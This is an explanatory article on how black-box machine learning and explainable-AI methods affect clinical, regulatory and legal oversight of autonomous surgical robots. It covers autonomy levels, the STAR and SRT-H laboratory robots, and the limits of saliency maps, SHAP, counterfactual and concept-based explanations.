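# Explainable AI and black-box machine learning as obstacles to oversight of autonomous medical devices

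## Autonomous surgical devices, black-box models and what oversight requires

Autonomous medical devices carry out tasks or make decisions in a patient's care with little or no human intervention. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery, implanted cardiac devices that correct abnormal heart rhythms, imaging systems that help to find abnormalities, and surgical robots with some autonomous functions. Some of these devices now rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Often, people can check the resulting model's answers but cannot follow how it reached them. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and research meant to make such outputs understandable.

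Parts of clinical oversight depend on someone being able to explain why a device acted as it did. A surgeon has to judge whether to let a robot continue, and if the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays. Both tasks get harder when the device acts on the output of a model that nobody can interpret, and how much harder depends on how much the device does by itself.

### Levels of autonomy

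*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the scale that most later work uses. It defined levels of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), as engineers had already done for automation in road vehicles. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scale to surgery and used it to classify the robots on the US market.

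| Level | Division of work | Surgical example | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The surgeon does everything | A remote-controlled arm that scales down the surgeon's hand movements | Outside the count |
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or restrains | An arm that keeps the tool inside a preset boundary | 42 |
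| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon specifies and starts a task; the robot performs it | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot generates plans; the surgeon chooses or approves one | A robot that mills bone to a patient-specific plan | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) | 0 |
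| 5. Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs an entire operation (hypothetical) | 0 |

For oversight, the most important distinction is between Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1, the surgeon controls the tool continuously, so it stops when the surgeon stops. At Level 2, control is discrete, so the surgeon starts the task, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong. Dental implant robots exist at both levels. In the Level 1 systems that *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes, the clinician holds the drill while the robotic arm steadies it and limits its path. In the Level 2 systems, the arm drills the bone or places the implant itself while the clinician supervises.

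A technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, distinguishes four functions that help tell the upper levels apart. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A Level 2 robot executes what the surgeon has specified. A Level 3 robot also generates the options. At Level 4, in the version by Lee and colleagues, the robot also selects the best plan but needs the surgeon's approval before it starts, and at Level 5 it no longer needs that approval.

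### Where marketed robots stand

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and identified 49 distinct surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two of them (86%) were at Level 1. The three at Level 3 were the TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; the Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplant. The figures count types of robot rather than operations, so a system used at thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that has barely sold.

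Newer sources report much the same. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on this count. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes current systems as fundamentally under human control, with limited autonomy in single tasks. Yang, Kang and colleagues report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) that no system has reached Level 5.

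Researchers number the levels of surgical autonomy differently. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 0, whereas Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1 and keep Level 0 for surgery with no robot. That is probably why *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* can place most commercial systems at Level 0 without any real disagreement about what the machines do. The ratings by Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) in *Surgery 4.0* are harder to reconcile. They rate robotic bone milling at Level 4, one level above Lee and colleagues, and give laser eye surgery the same rating. Both ratings seem high. In the eye operation, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser runs a programmed sequence, which is close to what Lee and colleagues call Level 2.

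A label of this kind may carry legal weight. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) call for universal standards for autonomy levels so that people can know in advance who is responsible for what. The FDA has favoured the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, reasoning that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. According to Lee and colleagues, seven of the 49 systems no longer fit that description.

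### Black-box models, interpretable models and explanations

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal workings they cannot follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Such a network passes an image through many layers of arithmetic that may use millions of numerical weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a surgeon would recognise. A manufacturer may also keep its model confidential, but disclosure alone would not make the model understandable. An engineer with access to every weight might still be unable to explain why the network mistook a shadow for a blood vessel.

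An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. A score that adds fixed points for age, blood pressure and heart rate is interpretable, and so is a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a second method produces afterward, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Because it comes from a separate method, the explanation can differ from what the model computed. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the two match.

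The phrase "black box" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion in this literature. In aviation it is the popular name for the flight recorder, and several writers propose a similar "black box" for surgical robots that would log what the machine sensed and did. Such a recorder is meant to help people find out what happened, which an opaque model may keep them from doing.

### Autonomy and opacity are separate properties

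Gumbs and colleagues describe pacemakers and defibrillators as working at "level 5 in all but name", since they sense the heart's rhythm and act on it for years with no clinician involved. Yet a conventional implanted defibrillator follows rules that people can understand. It measures the intervals between heartbeats, compares them with thresholds that a cardiologist has programmed, and delivers rapid pacing or a shock if enough beats come too fast. The rules can be hard to tune and the device can fire when it should not, but a cardiologist can afterwards read out the stored rhythm and see which rule it met.

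Most of the autonomy in marketed surgical robots is of this readable sort. Lee and colleagues found that it is mainly closed-loop control, in which a machine measures its position or surroundings, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Of the seven robots above Level 1, only the Senhance (Level 2) had machine-learning functions listed in its FDA documents. The manufacturer of another, the ARTAS iX, advertised such functions on its website, but they did not appear in the FDA summary.

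Devices that are opaque but not autonomous are just as common. GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in 2021, uses AI to mark possible signs of colon cancer on the screen during a colonoscopy. The doctor may not know why the software marked one fold of tissue and not the next. But the software does not move any instruments, and the doctor can look again before touching the spot.

Two products in Agler's presentation show how small the difference can be between a device that only uses machine learning and one that also acts on its output. Both use machine learning to recognise and track surgical instruments in the camera's view. Touch Surgery Aide then marks on the screen where an instrument has left the picture, while the Maestro System moves the camera to keep the instrument in the centre. The recognition task is much the same, but in the Maestro System a recognition error moves the camera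 inside the patient.

The FDA (2025) cleared the camera-moving function, called ScoPilot, for sale. The surgeon switches it on and chooses which instrument the laparoscope (the camera tube) should follow. A learned algorithm finds the instrument's tip in each image, and other software turns the tip's position into motion of the arm. The manufacturer placed conventional safeguards around the algorithm: limits on speed, acceleration and torque, brakes that engage after a fault, and an emergency stop. The algorithm does not keep learning during use. The public summary does not explain how the algorithm recognises a tip. The evidence for it is a performance test on separate videos, which included instrument brands absent from the training data, along with tests on cadavers and with users.

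That may well be enough for a camera holder. If the algorithm mistakes a glint for an instrument tip, the surgeon briefly loses the view and takes the camera back. Oversight is harder when a device operates a blade, acts as independently as the defibrillator and relies on an opaque image-reading network. No robot in the count by Lee and colleagues fits that description, but laboratories have built some that come close. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* includes among its examples of autonomous surgery a machine-learning system for gallbladder removal, which its developers tested on pig tissue outside the body.

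### The framework of O'Sullivan and colleagues

In 2019, when autonomous surgical robots were still mostly a prospect, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues made an influential attempt to set out the problem for surgery in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*. The group, which included lawyers, surgeons, computer scientists and a philosopher, reviewed the literature on these robots and found little evidence that they used learning algorithms at the time. Their main contribution was to split the vague question "who is responsible?" into three separate questions.

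Accountability, in their usage, is a system's ability to explain its actions, which requires at least a record of its inputs, internal state and outputs. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A robot cannot bear it under current law, so it falls on the manufacturer, the operator or whoever maintains the machine. Culpability is blame that can justify punishment. They state that only a human can be guilty, because a robot has neither free will nor conscience.

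O'Sullivan and colleagues call accountability a prerequisite for liability, because insurers and courts work from an account of what was done. Opacity therefore undermines accountability first. A robot can have a flawless recorder and still use a model that cannot be analysed. Investigators may then be able to recreate the model's state at the moment of the injury without understanding what caused the error. Whether a court needs to know that cause is an open question, and the answer may differ between a claim against a surgeon and a claim against a manufacturer.

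The paper's near-term remedy is the "doctor-in-the-loop", a phrase it uses for two different roles. In the passages on machine learning, it means a doctor who helps to train a model by supplying judgement where data are scarce. In the conclusion, it means a surgeon who stays in the "driving seat" while a robot performs routine tasks. A doctor's help in training a model gives no protection against mistakes it makes later, and a surgeon at the bedside may know nothing of how it was trained. The paper also calls explainable AI "urgently needed" in robotics, while conceding that nobody yet knew what level of explanation would earn doctors' trust.

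O'Sullivan and colleagues raise a problem with their own remedy. They imagine a surgeon operating remotely on a patient when the signal fails and the robot switches to autonomous mode to finish the operation. If the machine can take over, they ask, what is the human for, other than to provide responsibility? They see this as a possible reason never to remove the human from control. It can also be read as a warning, since a surgeon who is present only to take the blame does not help the patient.

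### The parts of oversight

Oversight covers several activities by different people at different times. Before a device reaches a hospital, a regulator must approve it on evidence that it is safe and effective. Before an operation, the surgeon must obtain the patient's consent, which requires giving the patient accurate and useful information about the risks. During the operation, the surgeon supervises, which means noticing a fault and stopping the device or taking over. Afterwards, if there is harm, investigators reconstruct what happened and a court or insurer assigns responsibility. Understanding how the device reaches its outputs is a separate activity that also helps with all the others to some degree, and the main dispute is over how much. A surgeon can supervise a good deal without understanding a mechanism, just as doctors prescribe some drugs whose action nobody has fully explained.

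Gumbs and colleagues base the governance of AI in the operating room on human oversight, explainability, auditability, and rules for what AI agents may do. They do not include consent. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, recommends that each automated function come with a declaration of where it may operate, how it can fail, how it hands control back, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it. After enough testing, a manufacturer could state most of this for a black-box model without seeing inside it, although the declaration would cover only the failure modes found in testing.

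Oversight is harder in surgery than in most of medicine because errors can be irreversible and there is little time to intervene. A radiologist who doubts an AI reading can look at the scan again or ask a colleague, but a surgeon cannot undo a cut through a bile duct. Agler warns that a device may execute an error before the user can interrupt it, and that people who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing, which leaves them less able to intervene when they must. A Level 3 bone-milling robot reduces this difficulty because the surgeon can inspect the whole plan before cutting starts. A model that chooses each movement from the latest camera image has no such plan, so the surgeon can only check its choices while the instrument is moving.

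Surgical patients are usually under general anaesthetic, so they cannot report that something is wrong or change their mind about the robot, whereas someone with an insulin pump can feel unwell, look at the reading and switch the pump off. Any protection for the surgical patient must therefore come from what they learned beforehand and from the people in the room.

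## How a learning surgical robot turns images into movements

A surgical robot that performs a task on its own must turn camera images into motor commands. Its designers can divide this work into stages whose results a person can read, or train neural networks to do most of it. Two laboratory robots that Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University worked on illustrate these two approaches. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews bowel along a plan that a person has approved. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) clips and cuts the tubes attached to the gallbladder, using movements it learned from recordings.

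### STAR: a plan that a person can check

STAR joins two open ends of bowel with a line of stitches, a procedure called anastomosis. If the stitches are uneven, the join may leak. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that works through small openings in the abdomen. One arm holds a motorised suturing tool and a second holds the cameras. Before the robot starts, a surgeon cuts the bowel, suspends the two ends in position and attaches fluorescent markers to the corners of the tissue.

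The robot first tracks the markers with a near-infrared camera, which can detect them through blood and thin layers of tissue. Because the bowel moves with every breath, the robot also has to detect when the bowel is still. A neural network classifies it as moving or stopped based on the markers' movement over the previous two seconds. Saeidi and colleagues trained the network on 9,294 labelled examples from pig operations. On synthetic bowel, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the better of two conventional methods that measured change between video frames.

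Once the tissue is still, a projector casts stripes on it, and a camera uses them to reconstruct the surface in three dimensions. Planning software then places stitches 3 mm apart between the markers. It produces two plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners, where a tight closure is harder to achieve. The software also checks whether the tool is likely to collide with the tissue at each stitch. The operator sees the plans on a screen and chooses one, an arrangement that corresponds to Level 3, conditional autonomy.

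The robot then moves to the first point and times its arrival for the end of a breath. The tissue then stays still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle takes half a second to pass through. An assistant clears the loose thread, the robot tightens the stitch, and the camera takes a new image. If any marker has moved by more than 3 mm, the software recommends a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and repeats the stitch.

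The breathing detector is the only black-box model in this chain. Its errors can blur the reconstructed surface or mistime a stitch, but the operator can check its label against the live image of the tissue. The later stages use geometry and fixed thresholds, so an engineer can retrace the calculations that determined where a stitch went.

The readable plan did not make the robot better than surgeons in every respect. Saeidi and colleagues compared five joins that STAR sewed in artificial bowel with eight sewn by surgeons. The surgeons sewed four by hand through small openings and four with a da Vinci, a remote-controlled surgical robot. STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt and spaced them the most regularly, but it took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons using the da Vinci.

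In four living pigs, STAR placed only 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, though a surgeon operating on a single comparison animal managed 57%. The team had added safeguards for the animals, including human approval before the needle fired. A week later, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could withstand. Two of STAR's four joins gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch, while the other two and the surgeon's held up to the test's limit of 1.2. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot can match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. The evidence for that is weak, because two of the four joins failed at low pressure and one comparison animal is too few to establish how well surgeons perform.

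STAR needed closer supervision in 2016, when it operated on bowel that surgeons had brought outside the body. It computed a single line of stitches, the operator monitored every sub-step, and 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) nevertheless reported better outcomes than those of expert surgeons, in pig tissue and in living pigs. One of the developers called the machine "the equivalent of a fancy sewing machine" in Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016).

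Later versions may depend more on learning. Regulators are unlikely to approve the markers easily for long-term implantation, so Saeidi and colleagues trained two further networks to find the corners of the bowel in ordinary images. They trained on 25 frames of a 45-second video and tested on 25 others from the same video, so the results show little about how the networks would perform on a different bowel. A robot that used these networks would take the end points of its plan from a black-box model. The operator would still see the plan before the first stitch and could notice a line that began in the wrong place.

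### SRT-H: movements learned from demonstrations

SRT-H relies on a policy rather than a plan of this kind. A policy is a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. SRT-H's developers created its policy by imitation learning, in which people perform a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the instruments' movements. Training then adjusts the policy so that its output π(*o*, *l*), given the images *o* and an instruction *l*, is as close as possible to the recorded movement *a*, on average over the recordings. A policy can meet this requirement without any representation of a bile duct or of the person's reasons for moving.

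In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to one phase of a cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal), in which a surgeon clips and cuts two tubes. These are normally the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The team divided the phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, withdrawing after each of these four actions so that someone can load a clip or change the instrument. The four actions and four withdrawals count as eight tasks, which the robot repeats on the right tube.

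*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data consisted of more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. Two research assistants with no clinical role recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them, and one of the two worked on 31 of the 34 organs. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* instead says that the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. An imitation policy copies the demonstrators in its recordings, so who they were affects what kind of skill the robot acquired.

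The assistants needed many repetitions from each organ. In most repetitions, they used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They let the clip lock or made the cut only in the last repetition. Software later added the closing movement to the cutting demonstrations.

A policy trained only on good demonstrations would have been vulnerable to its own mistakes. After a small error, the camera shows a situation that a competent demonstrator would never have been in, so the policy has no example to follow. Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 42% of the time. The team therefore recorded about 5,155 recovery demonstrations, in which the assistant deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected it.

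*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes how two models control the robot during the procedure. Every three seconds, the high-level model receives the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body). It outputs the next task in words, a corrective instruction, and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) gives "move the left gripper closer to me" as an example of a correction. The low-level model receives the selected instruction along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments. It outputs roughly the next two seconds of motion, which the robot carries out in short chunks.

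Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each, and nobody had to intervene in its movements. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. In one run, the clip applier was moving toward both tubes at once until a corrective instruction redirected it to one.

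SRT-H performed only one phase of the operation, and people loaded its clips and changed its instruments, so the headline about a full operation with no help is wrong. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer.

### Where opacity enters

The two robots give a supervisor different things to inspect.

| What a person may want to know | STAR (2022) | SRT-H |
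|---|---|---|
| Where the robot has located the tissue | Marker positions and a reconstructed surface | No separate output |
| What it will do next | A complete line of stitches, available before the first one | The name of the next task and about two seconds of motion |
| Where a person can approve its intentions | On the screen, before sewing starts | No approval step; a person can interrupt |
| Why it changes course | A marker has moved more than 3 mm, or the software predicts a collision | The high-level model has set the correction flag |

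SRT-H is opaque from the first step, when both models use neural networks to convert pixels into features, which are numbers that later layers combine into an output. Training selects features that help to reproduce the demonstrations, whether or not they correspond to anything a surgeon would look for. For example, Hansen and colleagues gave the research assistants a centre line on their display to show where the tubes should lie, and kept the camera still during the recordings. A policy trained on such data could perform well by relying partly on where the tubes usually appear in the picture. Tests on organs in the same position would not reveal this. There is no direct evidence that SRT-H takes this shortcut, but nobody could rule it out by reading the network's weights.

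The system also has no explicit model of anatomy. The task names refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which Hansen and colleagues describe as typically, but not always, the duct and the artery. An instruction to clip the left tube would be the same if that tube were the artery. The researchers excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or the artery branched. For the rest, people had already cleared enough tissue to make both tubes clearly visible. A surgeon who meets unusual anatomy can keep dissecting until the structures are identifiable, but SRT-H has no output for reporting that it has not identified them.

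Behaviour outside the training data is hard to predict for the same reason. STAR also works only in narrow conditions, since the bowel has to lie within a certain region, but its designers wrote some of the limits into the software. For example, the operator gets a message when a marker moves too far. The limits of SRT-H depend on how its networks generalise from the recordings, and people have to find them by testing. The correction flag is a limited safeguard here because the system learned it from errors that the assistants staged, and an unfamiliar situation may not resemble any of them.

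The team tested one change of appearance by using red dye to imitate blood, which the system had not encountered in training. It still performed well, which is some evidence that a change in colour alone does not make it fail. Bleeding in a patient can also hide a tube or obscure the lens, and the tissue moves as the patient breathes. The experiments on organs outside the body did not include these difficulties.

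### What the language layer reveals

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* claims that the language interface makes the system's decisions interpretable. This claim has some merit because the low-level model receives the instruction as an input, so the words help to produce the movement rather than just describe it afterwards. A surgeon who sees an instruction to cut before all three clips are in place has a clear reason to stop the robot.

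But the instruction does not include the reason for the next step. If the high-level model selects "cut the left tube", a reader cannot tell from those words which parts of the image led to that choice, or whether the model detected that the last clip had closed properly. The instruction also does not specify where along the tube the scissors will cut. The low-level model determines that as it generates the motion, and it outputs only positions, without an explanation. Designers could train the system to produce a sentence of justification as well, but someone would then have to test whether the sentence accurately described how the system made the choice.

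The language layer's reported accuracy is another reason for caution. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level model predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time and the correction flag 95% of the time, but chose the right corrective instruction, out of 18 classes of motion, only 70% of the time. Yet all eight procedures succeeded. The low-level model may have relied on the images when the instruction was wrong, or a better instruction may have arrived three seconds later. In either case, a surgeon could not rely on the displayed corrections to explain how the robot recovered.

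### Surgical models in 2026

Researchers are trying to replace policies for single procedures with more general ones. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so that one policy can perform many tasks. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) describes an early example, RT-2, which represents movements as pieces of text so that a robot can use knowledge learned from web data. Surgical versions have mostly controlled a single arm or concentrated on perception. In the basic design, the instruction comes from the user, so it reveals less about the model's choices than the instructions that SRT-H generates for itself.

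*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest effort so far, pooled 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot. It used the data to train a vision-language-action model called GR00T-H. On a structured suturing test, GR00T-H completed the whole task in 25% of trials, while no other model evaluated completed it once. Its average success across a 29-step suturing sequence on tissue outside the body was 64%.

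These results are far below SRT-H's perfect score, but sewing is a different task from clipping, so comparing the scores does not show which system is better. The results suggest that a general model is not yet dependable for surgery. In earlier tests on the same suturing benchmark, general-purpose models performed worse than a policy trained from scratch on suturing data alone. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weak performance to a shortage of surgical recordings rather than to network design, and they describe current surgical models as fragile when a procedure varies.

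They also trained a simulator that generates video of what would happen after a given movement. Developers could use it to test a policy in situations too dangerous to stage on an animal. But the simulator is itself a learned model, so a policy's success or failure in it could be due to the simulator's own errors.

*SurgVIL* (2026) extends imitation learning to open-source surgical videos to get more data, and *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) proposes a common test for vision-language-action models in keyhole surgery. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates policies for a simpler task, suture following, in which the robot helps a surgeon who is sewing. It concludes that such assistance is feasible.

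Some learned systems have already been tested in living animals. Nelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot held back tissue and packed gauze. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot control of the camera throughout complete kidney removals in living pigs. This task was longer than any of SRT-H's but less dangerous, because surgeons did the cutting.

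Gao and colleagues chose to turn images into camera movements in several steps, rather than with a policy that goes directly from one to the other. They argue that surgeons hesitate when they cannot anticipate a robot, which makes the operation slower and less safe. In their system, a neural network identifies the phase of the operation, the instruments and the tissue. A second component uses surgeons' eye-movement data to estimate where the surgeon's attention is. An explicit graph of expert rules then links these findings to a camera movement, so people can trace each movement to the scene that prompted it.

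The recognition network remains opaque, and it sometimes mistook a pause for active surgery when blood or smoke blocked the view. But because the phase is a separate output, Gao and colleagues could trace the error to phase recognition. If the policy had produced only camera movements, the same mistake would have appeared as an unexplained motion.

Learned policies for cutting and sewing do not seem to have been used on patients. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, still names the STAR study of four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous assistance, although a review of one specialty could miss a small trial in another. The FDA-cleared ScoPilot uses machine learning only to find the instrument.

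## What explanation methods show a surgeon and how reliable they are

People can trace the movements of the camera robot by Gao and colleagues because its designers put a readable step between image and motion. Many black-box models have no such step, so an explanation has to come from a post-hoc method. Most of these methods show only which parts of the input the output depended on. During an operation, a surgeon more often needs to know whether the output is right.

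Advocates of explainable AI expect that seeing what influenced a model will help doctors judge when to believe it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Singh, Dangi and Pokharel, 2026), a review of AI in neurosurgery, goes further and claims that clinicians cannot calibrate their trust in a model without understanding its reasoning. Experiments with clinicians give only limited support to the expectation that explanations improve doctors' judgment, partly because of what explanation methods compute.

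### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how strongly each part influenced the model's output. The simplest version shows the size of the gradient ∂*y*/∂*x*ₚ at each pixel, where *y* is the model's score for, say, "tumour" and *x*ₚ is the pixel's brightness. The gradient is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Saliency is the most common form of explanation in medical imaging, according to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*.

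Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses features instead of pixels. The late layers of an image network hold coarse grids, each of which records where a learned pattern appears in the picture. Call the *k*-th grid *A*ᵏ. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight by averaging the gradient over its *Z* cells:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

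*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Software enlarges *L* to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map. In one common network design, the grid is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers about a fiftieth of the image. In a view of the gallbladder, a single cell could contain both the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

*Unveiling the Algorithm*, a 2025 review of XAI in surgery by Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, describes using Grad-CAM alongside models that characterise tissue or outline tumours. Its heat map lets the surgeon check whether the highlighted area is the suspected tumour or a patch of glare. This can expose a crude error, but as Nicolson and colleagues point out, a saliency map shows where the model focused, not what it focused on there. If the map highlights a bile duct, the model may have recognised the duct, mistaken it for an artery, or responded to a reflection on its surface.

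### Shapley values

Models that predict surgical risk often work from a list of facts about the patient, such as age and laboratory results. For these, the usual method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the members, and the model's output is the winnings. For input *i*, the method takes every subset *S* of the other inputs and measures how much the output *v* rises when *i* joins:

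φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, so φᵢ is the average amount that *i* adds if the inputs arrive in random order.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia after surgery from two facts, smoking and poor lung function. Its output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with smoking alone, 0.4 with poor lung function alone and 0.9 with both. Adding smoking first raises the output by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Adding it after poor lung function raises the output by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Smoking's credit is the average of these two increases, 0.4. Poor lung function adds either 0.2 or 0.4, so its credit is 0.3. The two credits sum to 0.7, the difference between the outputs with neither and with both.

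Lopes and colleagues use a similar case to argue that such a breakdown lets a surgical team tailor care around the operation to the patient's risk factors. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review from August 2026, reports that risk models in cardiac surgery now routinely come with SHAP results, which researchers have used to identify the main contributors to predicted death and kidney injury. The review describes SHAP as useful for discussing single cases and exposing implausible model behaviour. In an example from Lopes and colleagues, a SHAP analysis revealed that a surgical risk model was giving Black patients lower priority for elective procedures, because it relied on variables that correlated with race, such as incomplete laboratory work and delayed referral.

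But the credits leave out information that a surgeon might need. The table compares the pneumonia model with another model that has different outputs but the same credits.

| Inputs present | Pneumonia model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit for A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Credit for B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A surgeon who sees a risk of 0.9 and a credit of 0.4 for A might conclude that the risk without A would be 0.5. That is correct for the alternative model, but the pneumonia model would give 0.4, because 0.2 of its output arises only when A and B occur together. The formula splits that 0.2 equally between A and B, and the displayed credits don't show that it depends on both.

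In 2019, O'Sullivan and colleagues raised a broader version of this worry, doubting that input weights could explain a system with many layers. Each weight in a simple points score means the same thing for every patient, but in a layered network the effect of one input can depend on all the others, and one number per input averages over that dependence. With two yes-or-no inputs, a person can avoid the problem by looking at the outputs for all four combinations, but 20 such inputs have more than a million combinations.

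Software therefore samples combinations instead of trying them all, which makes the credits approximate. Most models cannot accept a blank, so to calculate a result "without A", the software often substitutes values from other patients. This can create combinations that no real patient would have. Lopes and colleagues add that SHAP takes too much computation for real-time use. It is therefore better suited to planning an operation than to guiding one.

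### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a patient *x*, a model *f* and a desired output *y*′, the method searches for the *x*′ closest to *x* such that *f*(*x*′) = *y*′. If a model advises against an operation, the search might find that the model would have recommended it if the patient's lung function had been 10% better.

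Surgeons already reason in a similar way. *Can surgeons trust AI?* gives the examples of a surgeon wondering what would have happened if the tumour had been farther from the aorta, or if the patient had been five years younger. Changing that input and rerunning the model shows how the prediction would change, but not what would have happened to the patient. For example, a model may predict lower risk for patients who did not have a certain blood test because doctors order the test when they are worried. Cancelling the test would then lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

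Images are harder to alter than a list of facts because a second model has to generate the changed picture. Nicolson and colleagues warn that such models offer limited guarantees that the result is plausible and clinically meaningful. If the second model moves the bile duct and also changes the lighting, the surgeon cannot tell which change altered the first model's output.

Concept-based methods measure how a model responds to ideas that people have named. One version starts with two sets of images, for instance some in which a surgical clip is fully closed and some in which it is not. It finds the direction *v* in the network's internal features that separates the sets. For a new image with features *z*, it then computes

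*S* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*

where *h* is the part of the network that turns features into the output. A positive *S* means that more of the concept would raise the output. With SRT-H, developers could use this to test whether a closed clip makes the high-level model more likely to select "cut the left tube", which the instruction itself does not reveal.

People usually have to define the concepts and label examples in advance, so the method can miss a shortcut that nobody thought of. If SRT-H relied on where the tubes usually appear in the picture, a test of the concept "clip closed" would not detect it.

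Example-based methods display training images that resemble the current one. This lets a doctor compare cases, which is a familiar way to reason in medicine, but the network may measure similarity differently than a doctor would. For example, two images can have similar features in the network because of their lighting.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can look right to a surgeon but misrepresent how the model reached its output. For example, a method that mostly traces edges will highlight the outline of a tumour whether or not the model used it.

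In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used "sanity checks" to show that some saliency maps depend little on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to destroy what it had learned, and compared the maps before and after. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed a great deal, as maps that depend on the model should. Guided backpropagation, a method known for its crisp pictures, produced much the same map for the damaged network as for the intact one.

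Passing such a check is a minimum requirement, since it shows that the map depends on the model but not that the model used the highlighted region. A more demanding test blanks out the region and measures how much the output changes. This result can also be ambiguous, because an image with a blanked-out region is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output.

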